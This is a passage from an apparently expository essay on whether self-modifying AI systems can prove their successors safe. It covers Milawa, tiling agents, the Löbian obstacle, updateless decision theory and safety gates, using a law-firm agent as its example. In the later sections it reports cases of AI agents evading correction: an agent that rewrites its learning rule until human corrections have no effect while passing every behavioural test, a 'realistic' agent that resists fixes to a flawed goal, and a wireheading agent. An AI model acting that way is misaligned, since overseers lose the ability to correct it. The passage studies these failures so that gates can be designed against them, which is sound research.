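Suppose the Level 2 checker accepts $x$ as a proof of a formula $\varphi$. The fidelity claim implies that $\varphi$ also has a Level 1 proof. The kernel then adds $\varphi$ itself to its list of theorems without being given that proof.

Going from "$\varphi$ has a proof" to $\varphi$ is a real inference, because the first is a statement about proofs, while $\varphi$ may be about lists or numbers. By Löb's theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove in general that whatever it can prove is true. Milawa's logic doesn't need to prove this, because the inference is a fixed rule of the kernel, which `switch` cannot alter. The justification for the rule comes from outside the logic.

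Davis and Myreen supplied that justification in HOL4, a separate theorem prover based on a stronger logic, higher-order logic. They proved that every formula provable in Milawa's logic is true, that the kernel's source code follows that logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system built to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 x86 machine instructions, so the combined theorem extends from the meaning of formulas to machine code.

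Their proof that the kernel follows the logic includes the induction over versions. Assume that the current checker accepts only formulas provable in the original logic. If it has accepted the next checker's fidelity claim, that claim is provable and therefore true. So every formula the next checker accepts has a Level 1 proof, and the next checker satisfies the same assumption. This argument requires everything provable in Milawa's logic to be *true*. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a consistent logic can still prove that a proof exists when there is none.

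The combined theorem covers every possible input, including a checker written to deceive the kernel. But it allows Milawa to stop with an error message, so a Jitawa that always quit immediately would also satisfy it. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the entire series of upgrades on Jitawa. The run took five days and finished without an error.

The work also uncovered two minor bugs in the original kernel that many careful readers had missed. One let through definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen don't see how either bug could have led to a false theorem, but the bugs support the earlier point that the base case of the induction needs its own evidence. Some things must still be taken on trust, including HOL4, the model of the x86 processor, the operating system, and the HOL4 definitions of terms such as "true formula". Milawa and Jitawa together took about four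 person-years.

### A related result for a stronger logic

HOL can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL is the stronger logic, but proving HOL itself sound takes something stronger than HOL. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) works out what could be added to HOL. It starts from a copy of HOL defined inside HOL and proves results of the form "if the inner copy proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ holds".

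Earlier work had shown that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies the copy's axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which each term of $\varphi$ means the same as it does in the outer logic. If the inner copy proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true in that model and therefore in the outer logic too.

Building the model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Some assumption beyond HOL is unavoidable because, if $\varphi$ is a plain falsehood, the principle amounts to the claim that HOL is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove this claim if HOL is consistent.

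The assumption justifies only one step of trust, because the inner copy cannot use it. To trust proofs that assume $n$ of these cardinals, each larger than the last, the outer logic has to assume $n+1$. Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that may replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, but must never overwrite a certain file. They define safety for $t$ further updates. Each replacement leaves one fewer cardinal and one fewer update to cover, so the same argument works at every replacement. To cover any number of updates, the outer logic must assume that there are enough cardinals for every $t$.

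In return, the gate could be more permissive. Milawa admits a new checker only if the original rules could have proved everything it accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could instead require only that everything the new checker accepts is true, which could admit a checker that proves truths the old one cannot. They left this as future work.

### Why it worked, and how far it generalises

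The same approach now appears in practical software. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker in an operating system's kernel that checks proofs about small eBPF programs. The checker keeps its rewriting rules in a table, and its overall soundness proof relies only on each rule being sound, so adding a rule means proving that it "is sound and nothing else". The developers added 13 rules this way, and rechecking all the proofs took 4.7 minutes.

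Proof checkers suit this treatment because the property that matters has an exact definition. In Milawa, 800 lines of code define what counts as a proof, without reference to the outside world. Every level also represents formulas in the same way, so the fidelity claim can compare the conclusion of a new proof with that of an old one. If a level had its own notion of "formula", the conclusions could not be compared. A self-modifying agent could run into this problem if an upgrade changed its vocabulary.

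The property that makes Milawa safe, that it accepts only provable formulas, also qualifies it to check its successor. Keeping client files confidential doesn't make the law firm's agent any good at checking proofs about a new planner, so the firm needs a separate proof checker to approve upgrades. Milawa shows that engineers can make such a checker more powerful without making it less trustworthy. It is much less useful as a precedent for upgrading the planner, which is supposed to choose different actions afterward, whereas Milawa's upgrades leave the set of possible conclusions unchanged.

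In a research grant summary, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, Kumar (2016) proposed extending this kind of reasoning to agents that act. He wrote that an agent should modify itself only if it knows the change is an improvement, which at a minimum means trusting the modified agent to take only safe actions. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) describe an attempt in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. In their agent, an untrusted "suggester" proposes an action with a proof that it is no worse than a default action. A simple "verifier" checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails.

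By January 2017, the researchers had proved only part of the design correct. Kumar estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Safety is also easier to specify in Botworld because the researchers wrote the world's rules in HOL. This gives an exact meaning to one of their examples of "safe", that a particular robot survives. For AI systems in general, they considered proofs premature because it was still unclear what the specifications should be.

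## Can a system prove that a successor it cannot predict will stay safe?

Milawa could approve each new checker because Davis knew how to expand every step it might accept into steps of the original logic. A planner's choices have no such expansion. If the law firm's old planner could predict which messages the new one would send in every case, it would already plan as well as the new one, and the firm would have no reason to upgrade.

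Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this limit the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a self-improving agent therefore has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms. The online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, in its entry *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they could conclude from how it searched through possible games that it would play to win. The principle rules out approving a successor by checking its actions one at a time, though some actions can still be predicted. Anyone could have foreseen, for example, that Deep Blue would take a checkmate in one move. In a formal treatment, the predecessor has to prove something about *every* action the successor might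 take, without knowing which one it will be.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models an agent that must decide whether to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict. "Tiling" refers to the way an agent approves a successor much like itself, which then approves another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

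The agent has a proof system $T$, a list of possible actions, and a goal $G$ that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. It takes an action $b$ only if it finds a proof that $b$ leads to $G$:

$$T \vdash (\bar{b} \rightarrow G)$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\bar{b}$ is the statement that the agent takes action $b$. If the agent finds no such proof, it does nothing. This null outcome, written $\varnothing$, is assumed to be harmless.

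One of the available actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule, with a proof system $T'$. The predecessor builds it if it can prove that the result will be

$$\varnothing \lor G$$

that is, either nothing happens or the goal is met. Suppose $G$ is "the letter reaches the client it concerns and nobody else". The new planner may fail to send a letter at all, but any letter it does send has to reach the right person and only that person.

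This criterion already requires safety and not improvement. It doesn't compare the successor with its predecessor, or specify how often or how fast the successor must achieve $G$. A successor too weak to find any proofs would pass, just as Milawa could safely install a checker that accepts nothing. If $G$ is a prohibition that an idle agent satisfies, such as "no client file reaches an outsider", then $\varnothing$ implies $G$ and the criterion is a safety invariant. But much depends on $\varnothing$ being harmless, and a planner that stops acting the day before a court deadline can do a lot of damage.

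### Why the successor's proof is not enough

The predecessor's argument for building the successor has three steps.

1. From the successor's code, it proves that the successor takes an action $b$ only after proving in $T'$ that $b$ leads to $G$.
2. It infers that $b$ really does lead to $G$.
3. So if the successor acts, the result is $G$, and if it doesn't act, the result is $\varnothing$.

The difficulty is in step 2. If the predecessor could see $b$ and the proof, it could check the proof itself. Since it can't foresee $b$, it needs a general principle that covers whatever the successor may prove:

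$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

The box means "$T'$ has a proof of", so this reads "if $T'$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Now suppose that the successor uses the same proof system as its predecessor, so that $T' = T$. Löb's theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states for ordinary arithmetic, then applies:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

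The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. If $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$, then the enlarged system is consistent. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

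If $T$ contains the principle for every action, then $T$ proves that *every* action leads to $G$, including mailing all the firm's files to opposing counsel. If $T$ lacks the principle, the agent can't complete step 2 and can't approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this second problem the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues say the research that followed aimed to reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

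The obstacle remains even if the system no longer has to prove that its successor is an improvement. Löb's theorem holds for any statement $\varphi$, so the obstacle applies equally to "no client file will leak" and "the new planner will earn more". In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) encountered it in a model where the agent only has to prove that an action is no worse than a default, which can be doing nothing.

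They did find that the weaker demand helps in one respect, because a gate that checks only safety doesn't have to compare switching with not switching. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that switching is strictly better, so it needs an upper limit on how well it would do if it didn't switch. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could later "prove" anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that switching is strictly better.

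### Chains of theories

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor's. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Kumar's system, which used up one large cardinal per update, had the same difficulty. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but each successor still has a weaker logic than its predecessor, which is odd for a system meant to improve itself.

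Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for an endless chain of theories, numbered upward. Each $T_n$ contains ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that $T_{n+1}$ proves only truths unless the number $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular $n$, a mechanical check shows that it does not, so $T_n$ can prove that $T_{n+1}$ is trustworthy, and an agent could go on rewriting itself forever.

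The drawback is that these theories are consistent but unsound, so they prove some false statements, as Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013). A Löb-style argument shows that each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent that relies on them will therefore believe that the chain of trust breaks off at some finite $n$, although it never does if ZFC is consistent, which almost all mathematicians think it is.

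Fallenstein describes a sound chain that she and Paul Christiano found by weakening what each theory proves about the next. In their version, $T_n$ proves, under the same condition, only that $T_{n+1}$ is *consistent*. This is too weak to support every conclusion the successor might reach, but it is enough for prohibitions. Suppose the successor proves in $T_{n+1}$ that its action will never destroy the world. If the action did destroy the world, it would do so at some particular time $t$, and calculating the world's history up to $t$ would prove this in ordinary arithmetic. $T_{n+1}$ would then prove both that the world survives and that it doesn't. But $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, so the world survives. The argument assumes that the world is computable.

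One repair works for safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but fails for liveness properties such as "the letter will be sent eventually". This seems to me the best result in this line of work for somebody who wants only safety. It allows an unlimited series of successors with no false axioms, and it guarantees exactly the kind of property that the induction over versions needs.

The chain still has drawbacks. Each theory in it proves slightly less than the one before, although Fallenstein shows that from some point on they are all equally strong by a standard measure of mathematical strength. The agent also has to change its theory at every step, because an agent that uses $T_n$ can trust one that uses $T_{n+1}$ but not another that uses $T_n$. A list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, also called *Vingean Reflection*, notes that an agent with a strict safety requirement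 may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe if it stays as it is, and that an agent that uses a chain avoids this by rewriting itself every time it examines its own code.

Even memory becomes a problem. Suppose the agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook to save storage. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem but, for the usual Löbian reasons, not that the theorem is true.

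### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show what goes wrong if an agent trusts its successors too freely. The agent's goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

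Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain falls into the procrastination paradox because the agent falsely believes that the chain will break off at some finite $n$, where a version that can't trust its successor will have to press the button itself. That version never comes, so the button is never pressed. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox.

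Levine gives an example in which Löb's theorem leads to a better outcome. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because arithmetic proves that if there is a proof of their cooperation, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then also proves that they cooperate. A proof of cooperation makes FairBot cooperate, whereas a proof that the button will get pressed gives the button agent a reason not to press it.

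The paradox shows that a safety-only criterion does not guarantee liveness. Under $\varnothing \lor G$, each version may do nothing and leave the task to the next without breaking a rule. The induction over versions can't detect this failure, because it shows only that nothing bad has happened so far. Guaranteeing that the button gets pressed requires the kind of decreasing measure used in liveness proofs.

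A goal with a deadline, such as "file the claim by Friday", is a safety property, like the five-second limit on answering alarms, so Fallenstein's chain can cover it. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has a similar effect. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the weights have a finite sum, the agent can limit how much the distant future could matter, and can then state "this action is at least as good as the default" in a form that the sound chain supports. But not everyone wants to value the future that way. A commenter in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether there is any number of steps after which a wonderful civilisation could end and still be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

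### Safe for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main repair, parametric polymorphism (later "model polymorphism"), keeps the same proof system in every generation. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ that stands for some whole number, without saying which. The agent no longer has to prove that an action is safe forever, only that it is safe for $\kappa$ steps. The successor does the same. The new axioms let the predecessor reason that

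$$\Box_T\,\varphi(\kappa) \;\wedge\; \kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

so if the successor proves an action safe for $\kappa$ steps, the predecessor may conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$. That is all the predecessor needs, because building the successor used up one of its own $\kappa$ steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because what comes out is a weaker statement than what went in. And since the proof never used a particular value of $\kappa$, the designers can read it as holding for every value, however large.

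The button agent now behaves sensibly too. Its goal becomes "the button gets pressed within $\kappa$ steps". It can't justify waiting, because it doesn't know that $\kappa$ leaves any time for a successor to press it.

The agent loses full trust in its own copies. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. Imitating the copy would save time, but the agent can trust the copy only about future steps, one fewer than the current decision requires, so it has to work out the answer again.

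The method is also hard to implement. Creighton reported in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019) that the unfinished Botworld agent was based on it. More recent work tends to be limited to a fixed horizon. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in the successor over a limited number of steps.

### A checker that stays put

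Designers can also take the decision about trust away from the agent. Milawa does this with its fixed kernel rule, which people justified from outside the system. For a planner, the equivalent is a verifier that the system can't rewrite and that requires a proof in a fixed logic $T$ before each action. The firm can then replace the planner as often as it likes. No one has to predict the new planner's actions, because the verifier checks each one when the planner proposes it. The designers still have to believe that $T$ proves only truths, but they need to justify that belief only once, and they can use grounds that $T$ itself doesn't contain.

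In return, the system can never improve the logic used to approve its actions. If a later planner discovers better axioms, the verifier will reject any proof that uses them, and will block safe actions that can't be proved safe in $T$. This is probably a small loss for rules about which addresses a message may go to, since such proofs need little mathematics. Requiring a formal proof for every action, and hence a formal description of what the action does, is a larger practical burden. Still, this is the only proof-based repair that engineers have implemented in a working system.

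### Expected utility instead of proof

Real agents mostly act on probabilities, and Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

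In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give what they call mathematical sketches of a more positive result. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$10, and on tails it pays \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses \$10, so an agent using one of these rules refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

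Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this motive. In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation $o$ with the action that has the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs $p$, before it takes $o$ into account:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Their main theorem needs five assumptions:

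- A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further self-modifications.
- The world rewards behaviour only, so modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to do so and then behaving in the same way.
- The agent's best response to one observation remains best when it considers its responses to two observations together.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though not what they will be.
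- The agent expects a later choice of the best action to be worth at least as much as the best action actually is.

The proof compares forcing a later response now with letting the agent's later self choose it. The assumption about the world implies that forcing the response is worth no more than having the best possible response already in place. The last assumption implies that the agent expects its later self to do at least that well, so it gains nothing by interfering.

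Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens it by allowing the agent to misjudge its later choices, provided the error disappears on average as the agent learns. The assumption about best responses also excludes realistic cases. For example, an agent that has to press the same coloured button twice, with no memory of the first time, may press red for \$5 instead of green for \$10 because it expects to press red the other time.

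This theorem also has broader limitations as a basis for a safety gate. It concerns what the agent is motivated to do, so it doesn't cover a faulty upgrade that the agent adopts by mistake or that somebody else installs. It also allows the agent to be indifferent between changing and staying as it is. And it protects only the pursuit of $u$, so a perfectly stable agent can still trade confidentiality for other rewards, as a Gödel machine can.

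The theorem also has little bearing on upgrades, because an agent that can already identify the best action has nothing to gain from a better planner. The law firm's agent needs one because its planner misses good plans. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about which conditions would make properties tile for an agent with limited computing power.

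## Can a system keep its goals and constraints and still become less safe?

Suppose the law firm tells its agent never to send a letter that it expects to harm a client. The agent writes a new planner that contains the same rule, and the gate proves that this planner discards every letter it expects to do harm. If the new planner is worse at foreseeing harm, more clients will still get hurt. This is the main objection to separating safety from competence. Many constraints rely on the judgement of the system that follows them, so they prevent less harm when that judgement gets worse.

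Such constraints are common in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps fixed "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. Otherwise it wants the model to apply broad principles with good judgement, because specific rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. Even a hard constraint helps only if the model recognises that a request falls under it. A system can also become less safe without anyone editing its constraints. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that self-training makes agents refuse unsafe requests less often, and that patterns in an agent's accumulated experience can override its original constraints.

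### The same rule with worse predictions

Suppose a rule forbids any action that the system predicts will cause harm. The old version fails to recognise 1% of harmful actions, and its successor fails to recognise 5%. If each considers 1,000 harmful options, the old version lets 10 through and the successor lets 50 through. Both always follow the rule, since neither takes an action that it predicts will cause harm. A sound gate that checks only for compliance with this rule will therefore accept the successor.

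The amount of harm depends on which options the planner picks. If there were also 9,000 harmless options and the planner picked at random from whatever passes, the chance that a given pick is harmful would rise from about 0.11% to 0.55%. But planners don't pick at random, and the chance could be much higher if harmful letters tend to finish the job faster, for example because they skip a review. The planner would then favour the options it has misjudged.

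The mistake was to state the invariant S in terms of the system's predictions when the firm cares about harm. The repair is to put a limit on harm itself, for every version $A_n$:

$$P(A_n \text{ causes harm in a given year}) \le \delta$$

If a miss rate of 1% was just low enough to stay under $\delta$, the successor now fails. The gate therefore has to check how well the successor predicts harm, which is a form of competence. This is much less than a proof of improvement, since the successor may predict harm somewhat less well than its predecessor, as long as it stays under $\delta$.

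The firm can also measure this skill, unlike good reasoning in general, because people can label old letters as harmful or harmless. If the new planner recognises all of 299 randomly chosen harmful letters, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful letters like those. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the planner would have to recognise all of about 3,000. Neither result covers new kinds of harmful letters, which the new planner may come up with.

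The limit on the miss rate has to be a fixed number. If the gate only required each successor's miss rate to be at most 0.1 percentage points above its predecessor's, forty upgrades could raise the rate from 1% to 5%. Every upgrade would pass, much as every update did in Moser and colleagues' series of declining programs.

A fixed limit on harm can also be harder for a better planner to meet. If the new planner searches more widely and considers 10,000 harmful options, missing 1% of them lets 100 through. To keep the number at 10, it can miss only 0.1%, so it must predict harm better than its predecessor did. The weaker demand therefore does require some improvement, but only in one skill that the firm can test.

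Something similar seems to have happened with a real model, although people made the upgrade. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released up to that April, but rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, and people used it with less supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's analogy of a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because the seasoned guide can take them up harder mountains.

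### When a perfect agent chooses its own modifications

Goal preservation can also depend on the agent's judgement, if the agent decides which modifications to make. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and its policy or utility function for the next step. They compare three kinds of agent that differ in how they value the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
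|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Seeks it | Ends up pursuing only its own survival |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resists changes by others |

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it will then rate every future as perfect, and after that it has no reason to play good moves. The ignorant agent ignores that a new policy would change its later moves, so all self-modifications look equally good to it and it may adopt a terrible one. The realistic agent foresees that its modified self would lose games,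 judges this by its current utility function, and leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only safe modifications, in the following sense. If its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then for every history $h$ that it actually reaches, the policy $\pi_t$ in force at that time satisfies

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

$Q_1$ is an action's expected value under the original utility function, so the later policy's choice has the same expected value as the original policy's choice would have had. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this flaw gives the successor a strictly lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal agent therefore won't choose it, so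 the next policy is also optimal.

This resembles the induction over versions, but without a gate. Each version passes on *optimality*, a much stronger property than safety and one that no real system has. The result holds only for realistic agents, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that common learning methods don't produce them. Model-free agents learn the value of actions without modelling the world, so they don't judge future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning ignores how a modification would change later behaviour, because it values actions as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards. The result also assumes that the utility function doesn't itself reward self-modification, but a utility function learned from data might.

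### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their $\varepsilon$-optimiser begins with a policy that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best possible one, measured in expected discounted utility. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. They prove that, once the agent has had the chance to modify itself, its expected loss from step $t$ onward is at most

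$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

They also show that an agent can lose this much, up to a factor of $\gamma$. The first term grows exponentially with $t$, and the second is the largest possible loss.

The reason is that the agent discounts future losses. At step 1, it counts a loss of size $L$ that begins at step $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}L$. If its initial choice may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, then $L$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total at stake is 100. The possible loss is 0.027 if it begins at step 100, 1.5 if it begins at step 500, and the full 100 if it begins at step 918 or later.

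In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, each policy earns the full reward and hands over to the next, until one policy and all its successors earn nothing. With the numbers above, this series could work perfectly for 917 steps and then fail forever, but the loss as calculated at step 1 would be less than 0.01. The utility function stays the same throughout. An $\varepsilon$-optimiser that can't modify itself doesn't face this risk, because the same policy, with the same limit on its errors, makes all the later choices.

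Other imperfections don't grow over time. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. If it optimises perfectly, it still picks only successors that are optimal by its own lights, so self-modification doesn't add to the damage. But an error that doesn't grow can be enormous from the start. If the utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 out of 100 for the same numbers. If the agent's beliefs are off by $\varepsilon$, the bound is

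$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which comes to 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is accurate to within a factor of two, so a 1% error in predicting each next observation can cost about half of everything. For an agent whose safety depends on its predictions, this is at least as worrying as the exponential growth.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues point out that not every such agent will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. A gate could stop the growth by measuring each successor's loss from the moment of the switch instead of from step 1. It would reject the series at the first switch, when the loss measured from that point is just over 0.01. But this measurement requires knowing how well the best possible policy would perform, and nobody knows that for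 a law firm's agent. A limit on harm is easier to check because it doesn't refer to the best possible policy.

### Keeping the ability to learn

A planner that predicts harm well today will get worse at it as clients and laws change, unless it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask when self-modification destroys this ability. Their agent makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. Some edits enlarge the family of models the agent can choose from when it learns. Wang and colleagues measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can fit under every possible labelling. If the family has too much capacity for the available data, the agent can memorise the examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

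The central theorem concerns a strong kind of guarantee: some fixed number of examples is enough for nearly the best possible accuracy, with high probability, wherever the data come from. This guarantee survives self-modification if and only if a single finite $K$ limits the capacity of every family $H$ that the agent's edits can reach:

$$\sup_{H \text{ reachable}} \mathrm{VC}(H) \le K < \infty$$

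With such a limit, the gap between a model's error on $m$ examples and its true error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{K/m}$. Without one, the number of examples needed to keep that gap small can grow indefinitely. The tension arises if the utility function rewards the agent for fitting the data it has and adds even a small bonus for capacity. The agent can then approve an endless series of edits, each of which provably raises utility while adding capacity.

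Taken literally, the condition rules out very little, since any machine with finite memory has finite capacity. In practice, the size of $K$ relative to the amount of data matters, and Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. They also discuss the objection that modern neural networks often generalise well despite having far more capacity than the theory recommends. They answer that one oversized model may be fine, but an agent that enlarges itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. In their experiment, the agent without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the agent with one. This fits their answer, but an agent that loses a guarantee covering all possible data may still be able to learn from the data it actually gets.

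To stay on the safe side, they propose a two-gate rule. It accepts an edit only if

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{capacity} \le K(m)$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error on a separate validation set, $\varepsilon_V$ allows for sampling error in that set, and $\tau$ is the gain an edit must show. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The error can't fall below zero, so with $\tau = 0.01$ the rule accepts at most 100 edits under a given cap.

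The first condition of the two-gate rule tests for improvement, so the rule is not purely a safety check. But the learnability theorem depends only on the second condition, the cap. A firm that cared only about preserving the ability to learn could therefore check just the cap, which for many neural networks means little more than counting parameters.

The same researchers went further in June 2026. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that the ability to learn from correction should itself be a safety invariant. It calls a system teachable if people can still correct it after any series of self-modifications that its controls permit. Its example is an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. Over time the agent edits its learning rule so that corrections count for less and less, until they have no effect.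 Meanwhile, it keeps getting better at its tasks and passes every test of its current behaviour.

Strictly preserving an agent's goal conflicts with keeping the agent teachable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function from people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The realistic agent is therefore safe only if its first goal was right, and a designer who doubts this has good reason to preserve correctability through self-modification and let the goal change.

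Wang and colleagues propose a gate outside the agent's control that rejects any edit that lowers teachability below a set minimum. One way to measure teachability is to give the system a fixed batch of corrections and see how much its behaviour changes on related cases outside the batch. Their evidence that teachability can decline unnoticed is weak. In a small synthetic experiment, a learner that kept training past its budget was about as accurate as one that stopped (0.915 against 0.917). A fixed correction improved the first learner's accuracy by 0.0044 and the second's by 0.0050, but the reported spread around each improvement is several times the difference between them.

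An agent that learns easily from corrections will also learn from bad ones, including instructions to leak files. The invariant therefore has to specify whose corrections the agent may learn from, and something other than the agent's own judgement should probably check where they come from.

### Which rules need a competence check

The objection from judgement applies to some of the law firm's rules and not to others, depending on what enforces them.

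| Rule | What enforces it | What the gate has to check |
|---|---|---|
| No outgoing message contains a client's name | A fixed filter | All mail still passes through the unchanged filter |
| The agent spends at most \$500 a day | The payment system | The agent has no other way to pay |
| Access to a client's files ends with the case | The permission system | The agent can't renew its own access |
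| The agent sends no letter that it expects to harm a client | The planner's predictions | The miss rate on labelled letters is below a fixed limit |
| The agent adopts no policy that serves its goal less well | The agent's own comparison of policies | Its errors are below a fixed limit, measured afresh at each switch |
| The agent stays open to correction | Its learning procedure | It still responds to a fixed batch of corrections |

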